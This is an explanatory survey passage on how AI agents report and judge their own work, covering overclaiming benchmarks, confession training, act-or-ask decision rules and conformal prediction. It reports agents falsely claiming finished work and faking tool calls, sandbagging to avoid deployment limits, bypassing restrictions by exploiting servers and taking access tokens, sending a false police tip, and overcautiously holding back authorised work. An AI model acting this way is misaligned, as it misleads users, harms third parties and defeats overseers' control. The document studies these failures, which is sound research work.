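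Training the evaluator separately was less successful. The researchers trained a small model to imitate a larger model's assessments of a fixed collection of attempts. The imitation worked, but using the small model's assessments as rewards made the later training unstable. They attribute this to the evaluator having been trained on old attempts rather than on-policy, on attempts from the changing agent it had to judge.

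*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to write mathematical proofs and to check them. Rewarding only the final answer would not teach the model to write sound proofs. Training alternates between two stages:

1. The verifier learns to find faults in proofs. A further check, called meta-verification, examines whether those faults are real.
2. The proof writer earns rewards based on verification. It learns to look for problems in its own proof and fix them before submitting it.

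Meta-verification matters because a verifier can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, but the verifier rejects it because of a nonexistent error in another line. Rewarding the verdict alone would reinforce the invented criticism, and a writer who followed that criticism would change the wrong line. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that meta-verification greatly reduced such invented faults and that the finished model performed strongly on competition mathematics.

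As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to check. The system then uses more computation to verify new proofs and labels them based on the results, without human annotators. Those labels train the next version of the verifier. But if every check misses the same gap in a proof, the system labels the proof as correct and trains the next verifier to accept it.

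## What agents report about the work they have done

When an agent finishes a job, it writes a report that the user relies on to decide whether to merge the code, release the product or look more closely. The report is a self-evaluation, and people often act on it without seeing the steps behind it. It contains many claims, unlike a single numerical estimate of the chance of success. Some are matters of fact, such as whether the agent opened a file.

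### Wrong work, unfinished work and false reports

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix auth.ts and then review the ten other files that depend on it.

| What the agent did | What it reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed ten files and missed a bug | "I reviewed all ten files and found no bugs" | The work is wrong |
| Reviewed six files | "I reviewed six of the ten files" | The work is incomplete |
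| Reviewed six files | "I reviewed all ten files" | The work is incomplete, and the report contradicts the record |

Only the last report is an overclaim. Overclaiming means reporting work or completion that the agent's own record contradicts, so anyone with the log of tool calls can test for it without knowing whether the agent meant to deceive or whether the code works.

Agents often do poor work without overclaiming. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents from written requirements. The best builder averaged only 19.1 out of 100 on new cases. But when the researchers compared 42 final reports with the builders' records, they found only six in which the builder claimed completion against the evidence. A builder can truthfully report a high score on its practice cases and still deliver an agent that fails on new ones. In 11 runs, the builders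 finished with at least 90 points on the practice cases, but their agents averaged 9.9 on the new cases.

### OverclaimBench

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaiming with OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks. They planted 15 defects in the material.

| Task | Documents | Example of a planted defect |
|---|---|---|
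| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | The service stores and returns full payment-card numbers |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | A batch request checks permission only for the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | A proof contains a wrong step |
| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | A backup job reports success while failing |

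Eight commercial models worked in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open models worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to cheat.

The test for whether an agent had read a file was lenient. A program counted a file as "touched" if a tool returned even one line to the model that appeared only in that file. A keyword search that returned one such line of a 300-line file was enough. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed a complete review.

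Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The last three columns of the table divide up those incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Complete review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
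| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33.3% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 14.9% | 22.4% | 62.7% |
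| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| All models | 774 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falls in either of the last two columns, which together cover 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but about three quarters of its incomplete reviews gave the user no sign that anything was missing.

These figures understate how much the agents left unread. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines, and the benchmark never counts these runs as overclaims.

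#### Missed defects

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Did not mention the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects at an even higher rate, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hard to find. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not, so the false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. But users who read a false claim don't know to look further, as they would if the agent had admitted the gap.

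Reading the right file did not always lead to an accurate report. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the wrong step correctly, without mentioning the change, and then approved the proof. In those runs it also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without one.

These rates apply to long, demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough reading difficult, because agents did not reliably overclaim when given simpler collections of files.

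### Handing parts of the review to subagents

A subagent is a second agent that takes on part of a job and reports back to the first. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
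| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The paper concludes from the fourth row that subagents do not make reports more honest. The last row, which follows from the two above it, is more useful for choosing how to run a review. Delegation reduced the total number of misleading reports because more reviews were complete. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the user was even less likely to find out. With Claude Fable 5, the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 65% to 100%. Delegation may also have changed which reviews stayed incomplete, so the fourth row does not isolate its effect on honesty.

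### Disputed claims in real projects

OverclaimBench tests one kind of job, while *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. A model searched the conversations for moments when the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118 supported cases. In 22.6% of them, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That figure is a share of complaints rather than of all agent reports, and it excludes false reports that developers never noticed.

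Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became less frequent overall, but a growing share of them involved inaccurate reports. The increase in share was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions, so part of it may come from a shift towards command-line agents. Inaccurate reports made up 26.7% of complaints about command-line agents, compared with 20.4% for editor-based agents.

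Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 339 disputed claims from that study's cases with the agents' records and found that 69.3% overstated the success of the work. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's request to merge the code still showed conflicts. In another, the agent had also done real work and passed tests, but it reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined an older version.

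In the other claims, agents misdescribed an observation, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. One agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10.

How the researchers selected these cases probably raised the share of overstated success. A claim entered the study only if a user challenged it and the agent then admitted the problem. Users soon notice when a program the agent said it had fixed still fails, but they rarely count the tasks on a list again. The cases also came from a category that Tang and colleagues had defined as misreporting the status of work, with falsely reported success as the example.

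Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate sample of 435 work reports, regardless of whether anyone had complained, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of them. This figure is not directly comparable to the 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs that falsely claimed a complete review, because "unfaithful" also covers claims that go beyond the evidence without contradicting it. An example is promising that a program will start normally when the agent has tested only one part of it.

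False reports also take time to sort out. After a user challenged one, handling the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6 minutes).

### What accurate reports leave out

Everything in an agent's report can be true and the report can still leave out something the user needs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on 37 software issues in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They paused each agent at four points and used a model to write questions about its work so far, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. The table shows how well 4,799 questions could be answered from different sources.

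| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| A copy of the agent, continuing from the same point | 93.6% |
| A reader with the full record | 92.7% |
| A reader with everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| A reader with only the agent's reports | 52.0% |

In one case, an agent working on Django, a web framework, found that a password change could cause a server error when certain users returned on another device. The agent did not explain this in its reports.

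In 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the gap was still 34.8 percentage points at the last stage, even though the agent was specifically asked to assess the remaining risks at that point. Not every missing detail matters to a supervisor, but the gap was 36.1 points among questions that two models had independently judged relevant to supervision. The most common problem was that a report mentioned an event but gave too little detail to answer the question.

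### Why reports overstate the work

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and blames it mainly on training. Greenblatt argues that when graders can't easily check a task, they reward work that looks complete, so the model learns to skip difficult parts without mentioning them. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 had to reproduce the experiments in a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without noting this in its output.

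Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from personal use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on unusually hard jobs that ran unsupervised for a long time. Greenblatt estimates about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, on jobs as demanding for the models of that time as these were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Several other findings fit this account. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. They also report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks. A harder task takes more effort to complete but no more effort to claim as complete. In *AgentSWE*, nine reports contradicted the record, including three on tasks that involved improving an existing agent. All nine claimed completion, and no report that admitted partial failure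 contradicted the record.

Random slips don't easily explain this pattern, because they would sometimes make an agent report less than it had done. A general tendency for agents to judge their own work too favourably could explain it. None of these studies changed the training rewards and then measured overclaiming, so the link to training remains an inference.

Losing track of a few files can't explain why, in OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. All the material for each task also fitted into every commercial model's context window, with the largest task filling 76% of the smallest window. Context limits might matter in other settings, since Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a job finished just before it ran out of room in its context window.

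Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all their cases to lost context, but they could not determine the cause in about half of the cases that involved inaccurate reports. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against lost context as a cause. The agents in Xu and colleagues' study could usually answer questions about their work, which suggests that much of the missing information was still available to them.

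A main agent may repeat a subagent's claim without checking it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can do this in the model's system card, the safety report published with it. Subagents may therefore add to false claims about completed work, but agents also make such claims without them. Opus 5 never used subagents in the main OverclaimBench runs, and it still falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete ones. When Smyth and colleagues prohibited subagents for all six models, 80.7% of incomplete reviews were still misleading.

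Developers now check their own models for overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding sessions. Such scores may not predict what a particular user will see. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 considerably less honest than their system cards suggested, and attributed part of the difference to using them for unusual work.

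### Checking each claim against the record

If the record can expose an overclaim, a program can look for it before the user reads the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a report into checkable claims, finds the relevant records, and judges whether they support each claim. Its instructions follow the types of error the researchers had found in disputed reports. They compared the detector with simply asking the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to find any unfaithful claims. Both could read the full record.

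| Result on 2,356 claims | Detector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. The detector caught this, while the simple request did not. As with the critiques of Blocksworld plans, spelling out what to check seems to help, though the comparison doesn't show which part of the detector made the difference. The detector still missed 13% of unfaithful claims, and its results may somewhat overstate its performance because the labels used to score it could contain the same mistakes.

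The method depends on an accurate record. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI in which agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues report clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The harness should therefore keep the record where the agent can't change it.

Agents can also write reports that are easier to check. Yang and colleagues recommend that, for each claim, the agent state which version it concerns, how the agent checked it, and what remains unchecked. For auth.ts, the agent might write: "All three tests passed after my last edit. I have not tried logging in through the website." The researchers have not tested whether reports like this change users' decisions.

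Xu and colleagues tested whether better-written reports convey more. They had a model rewrite reports from the full record at about the same length, and readers' scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. In another test, briefly mentioning a missing event made no detectable difference, but adding evidence about it raised scores by 19 points over the mention alone. That gain probably overstates what an agent could achieve, because the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose the evidence.

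### Rewarding a separate honest report

Agents often describe their work more accurately when asked about it. Greenblatt found that when asked, "did you complete the full instructions?", Claude would typically admit straight away that it had not. Unlike "Are you sure?", this question is about what the agent did, and the answer is in its record.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training models to report honestly on their own work. After answering, the model is prompted for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

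A model could still try to fool the reward model with a false confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick. In the confession, a denial might also have a 50% chance of being believed. But the model can show exactly how the trick works, and if the judge accepts that explanation 90% of the time, honesty earns more. In general, honesty pays whenever

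P(judge accepts an honest confession) > P(judge accepts a false one)

OpenAI tested this by training a model to write sentences with exact numbers of words, using a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge often accepted it. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but those became more accurate during training. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had broken the instructions.

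On a wider set of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI describes this as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of cases, and 44% if it did so in 10%.

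Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate even before training. When it had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to admit a specific failure instead of expressing doubt. The exception was a test whose instructions ruled out deployment if the model scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers on this test but did not explain that it had done so to avoid a high score.

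Most missed confessions occurred when the model had misunderstood an instruction or had not noticed its mistake. The method is therefore better suited to detecting overclaiming than errors in the work. An agent may be able to report that it skipped four files, but it can't report that a fix is faulty if it believes the fix works. The model may also leave out problems that the confession format does not cover.

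OpenAI trained confessions only on a small scale, and the published tests did not include long reviews like those in OverclaimBench. Its earlier remedy, adopted after the problems with o3, was to train models on impossible tasks and reward them for admitting failure. This did not prevent overclaiming on OverclaimBench, where 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. Honest reporting may also weaken as training continues. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong? Failure Disclosure Is Unstable Under Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this problem in a controlled setting and does not estimate how common it is in real use.

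## Deciding when to act, ask or stop

An honest report comes too late if the agent has already sent the wrong email or deleted the wrong file. Before taking such an action, the agent can choose to go ahead, ask someone, or stop. The best choice depends on how likely the action is to succeed and how much harm a mistake would do.

### The basic rule

Let p be the chance that an action succeeds, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it fails. Stopping is worth 0. The expected value of acting is

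pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only when

p > L / (G + L)

If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, the agent should act when success is more likely than failure. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the agent should act only when it is more than 99% sure of success.

The agent can also ask a person to approve the action, but the time and delay reduce the value of the outcome by c. If the person always approves right actions and blocks wrong ones, asking is worth pG − c. Asking is better than stopping when p is above c/G, and better than acting without asking when p is below 1 − c/L. The table sets G to 1.

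| Loss from failure | Cost of asking | Stop | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Below 9% | Never | Above 9% |
| 1 | 0.1 | Below 10% | 10% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 1 | 0.3 | Below 30% | 30% to 70% | Above 70% |
| 99 | 0.1 | Below 10% | 10% to 99.9% | Above 99.9% |

Asking is never worthwhile if c exceeds GL / (G + L), so the agent in the first row shouldn't ask about small mistakes.

All of this assumes that the agent's estimate of p is accurate. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro gave its finished patches an average 77% chance of success, but only 22% succeeded. If G and L are both 1, an agent with those averages would expect 0.77 − 0.23 = +0.54 per task but get 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56. It should stop, but its estimate is well above the 50% threshold for acting.

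A small penalty for asking gives some protection against overconfidence. If the penalty is 0.1, the same agent asks, because its 77% confidence is below the 90% threshold for acting, and it averages 0.22 − 0.10 = +0.12 per task. If the penalty is 0.3, it acts and averages −0.56. The protection also depends on the reviewer, since one who approves half of the wrong actions lowers the +0.12 average to −0.27.

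### Success, permission and harm

An agent can complete its task and still do something it shouldn't. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the security firm Aikido tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated gym's booking system. In nine of ten runs, the agent got past the gym's restriction on when customers could book. The agent could have correctly predicted success in those runs, but that prediction wouldn't have helped it decide whether to go ahead.

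Harm to other people can enter the sum as a separate term. If an action has a probability h of causing damage D whether or not the task succeeds, its value is

pG − (1 − p)L − hD

Suppose an agent can finish a job by emailing a customer list to a supplier. The email is certain to complete the job, for a gain (G) of 1, but it has a 5% chance of exposing private data, for a harm (D) of 50. The expected harm is 2.5, which is more than the gain, so the agent should not send the email.

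Permission is harder to include in the calculation. If the gym hasn't agreed to early bookings, a bigger gain for the customer doesn't make them acceptable, because the agent has no authority to make that trade. An agent therefore has to judge separately whether an action will work, whether anyone has allowed it, and what it might damage.

### Reversibility

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is reasonable. Deleting it permanently is riskier, although the request is the same.

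L is smaller when an action can be undone. If L is 99 when an important file is lost for good and 1 when it can be restored, being able to restore it lowers the threshold for acting from 99% to 50%. This assumes that someone notices the mistake in time. If there is a 90% chance of that, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.8, and the threshold is about 92%. If an agent regularly reports setbacks as progress, even its reversible actions are riskier, because nobody knows that there is anything to undo.

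An agent that is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident about the rare actions that can't be undone. Suppose an agent makes 990 ordinary edits and ten permanent deletions, and states 99% confidence in each action. If every edit succeeds and every deletion is a mistake, its expected calibration error is zero, because 99% of its actions succeeded. But with a gain of 1 per successful edit and a loss of 99 per mistaken deletion, the ten deletions cancel out the gains from all 990 edits.

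Testing deletions separately requires a lot of data. When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. So 300 deletions without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Supporting a 99.9% threshold takes about 3,000 deletions without a failure.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, 2026, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the page had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.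 It then submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude's instructions forbade it to sign in or register on a site, buy anything, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Judged only as an example task on a web page, submitting the false tip was a success, but it could have harmed investigators and a grieving family who had no part in the test.

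The website's filter limited the damage by sending the tip to spam, so it never reached investigators. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. A 30-day window for undoing the action would have closed well before then.

In other cases, Claude bypassed an obstacle to its task. When Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool for a scientific analysis, it exploited a flaw in a script to run commands on the university's server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the required fee. It also used tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map to send requests directly to the map's server.

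#### How often agents work around a restriction

When Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping, Anthropic calls this persistence. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying most of the reported behaviours were persistence. That is a share of the behaviours Anthropic chose to report, not of all the times Claude met a restriction, so it isn't a failure rate.

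Rates from other sources range widely:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated gym, Claude Opus 4.6 | Bypassed the restriction in 9 of 10 runs |
| Cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs |
| Anthropic's monitoring, reported for Claude Mythos Preview | Circumvented a restriction in under 0.01% of completions |

The middle row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards against hacking disabled. The last row comes from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card.

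The low figure from monitoring doesn't show that an agent will stop when it meets a restriction. The first two tests put an obstacle in front of the agent, but most ordinary completions probably contain none. The figure also leaves out any cases that monitoring missed.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline, dropped others, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built tooling that blocked every case in the report in tests, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how well the tooling will work on new ones. Anthropic is also changing its training, but acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet enough.

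Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. In some of those incidents, the models had tried to stop the task. But Anthropic also edited a transcript from one incident so that it contained stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still carried out attacks when it continued from that transcript, even though it acknowledged that they were more likely to cause real harm.

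### Why agents may not learn to stop

The basic rule suggests one reason agents persist. With a simple outcome reward, a failed attempt earns 0, the same as stopping, so L and the threshold for acting are both 0. An agent that maximises this reward should try anything with the slightest chance of working and never stop early. To make stopping worthwhile, the developer has to score a harmful or unauthorised attempt below an honest statement that the agent couldn't do the task.

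Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks that agents can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside systems in pursuit of its task and behaved worse than it had before this training.

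Impossible tasks also cause problems in testing. Anthropic advises evaluators to check that every challenge can be solved, because agents often look for another way in when a target is offline. It also advises writing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. In its own evaluation prompts, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, which may have made the model less likely to treat the systems it found as real.

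### Whether agents ask when they should

Asking works only if the agent recognises that it needs an answer and the user can give one. Pochampally tested the first condition with 156 short scenarios, each containing an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and the majority label was treated as correct. The table shows results for six of the ten models.

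| Model | Acted when the annotators would not | Held back when the annotators would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |

At Claude Sonnet 5's rate, an agent would needlessly interrupt the user ten times in 50 actions the user would have allowed. Real work should produce fewer interruptions, since most actions are less ambiguous than the ones in this test.

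The standard is loose. Each annotator Pochampally held out agreed with the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios. A crude policy can also reach high agreement. A keyword rule that Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios matched the annotators 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the models did. But the rule changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature, such as whether the user could undo the action.

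When an action was irreversible, the share of trials in which the models took it fell by 17 to 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. These estimates are approximate because each is based on 12 pairs, and about half of the pairs for stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way.

#### Judging an action and taking it

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments and 4.2% of its tasks. The models' leniency towards their own actions may explain part of the drop, but the set-ups differed in several other ways. In the tasks, for example, the model had to come up with the action on its own, and the prompt did not mention permission.

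According to Pochampally, *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found a related gap, in which models that label an action as one to block can still prefer to take it. To know how often an agent will ask, a developer has to observe it at work.

Some agents mention a problem only after acting. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents had to cancel a record when more than one matched the request. When Qwen3.5-27B saw a page with both records and went ahead anyway, it mentioned the other match in 63% of its final messages, after the cancellation had gone through. The same paper found that some agents ask even when nothing is unclear.

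In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking first and reported it as a success. The instruction had changed from archiving selected items to deleting far more, which should have raised doubts. In another case, a model attempted a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds.

Results from other 2026 benchmarks differ on which error is more common. Pochampally reports that agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs in AuthorizationBench, which has 286 tasks based on real cases. They did so less often when they asked the user first. But in SteerBench-Work, models that judged a proposed action were far more likely to hold up authorised work than to allow unsafe work. The results probably depend on the mix of cases and on whether the model acts or only judges.

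#### Questions a user can answer

An agent's question helps only if the reply settles the matter. When the agent ended a task with a question, Pochampally replied only "yes." The agent went ahead after 97.5% of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only 33.3% of questions about timing, since "yes" doesn't answer "now or later?" After each unclear question, the agent has to interrupt the user again.

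Written rules reduce the need for questions. Three of the models followed explicit policies with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. But even sensible rules can have gaps, as the list of prohibited actions in Claude's instructions did in the police tip case.

In the recorded coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, developers corrected the agent or objected to its actions about four times for every five sessions. This gives a rough idea of how often users have to step in during ordinary work, which test scenarios can't measure. In those cases the user interrupted the agent, often after it had made the mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents asked first.

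### Conformal prediction

An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below a threshold needs a way to choose that threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases and does not require the model's confidence to be well calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model.

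In their example, a user asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers collect N past scenarios and label the right next step in each.
2. The language model proposes four possible steps for each scenario. The program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence.
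3. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right option little weight.
4. The program sorts the scores and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate. Call this score q.
5. In a new scenario, the program keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
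6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose N is 400 and ε is 10%. The position is 401 × 0.9, which rounds up to 361. If the 361st score is 0.7, the program keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.3. A robot with 0.55 confidence in the plastic bowl and 0.35 in the metal one keeps both options, so it has to ask. With 0.80 and 0.10, it would keep only the plastic bowl and go ahead.

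The guarantee is

P(the right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions among them. The chance that it falls within the first 361 is 361/401, or just over 90%. If the person always answers correctly, the robot completes at least 90% of tasks. This figure is an average over possible sets of past scenarios, so Ren and colleagues use a stricter threshold that makes the guarantee hold for 99% of those sets.

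#### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal prediction limits how often the robot fails to ask for help when it needs it, but not how often it asks unnecessarily. If the model can't tell good options from bad ones, the prediction sets become large and the robot asks nearly every time, even though the guarantee still holds. Asking less often requires a model that distinguishes the options better, and conformal prediction doesn't improve that ability. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues reduced human help by 10% to 24% compared with other methods.

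The error rate also covers all tasks, including those where the robot asked. Suppose ε is 10% and the robot faces 1,000 tasks, asking in 800 and acting alone in 200. The guarantee permits 100 misses. If all 100 occur in the 200 tasks where the robot acts alone, it is wrong in half of them. For single answers, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) controls the error rate among only those the system accepts.

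An average over all actions can hide a high rate for dangerous ones, as it did with the ten deletions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a recent successor, divides tool calls by role to avoid relying on a single overall rate to control risk.

#### When the agent's actions change the data

The ranking argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that the old and new cases could have come in any order. Steps within a task aren't exchangeable, because what the robot does at one step changes what it sees at the next. A wrong move can also lead to a situation that isn't in the past data.

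A guarantee for each step would also be too weak for a whole task. If each step has an independent 95% chance of including the right option, the chance that all 20 steps of a task include it is 36%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that better calibration of individual steps does not guarantee calibration over a whole trajectory.

Ren and colleagues solve part of the problem by treating each whole task as one case. A task's confidence is the lowest confidence the model gave to the right option at any step. The program sets the threshold from these values and applies it at every step. The guarantee covers the whole task, but the lower threshold keeps more options in each set, so the robot asks more often.

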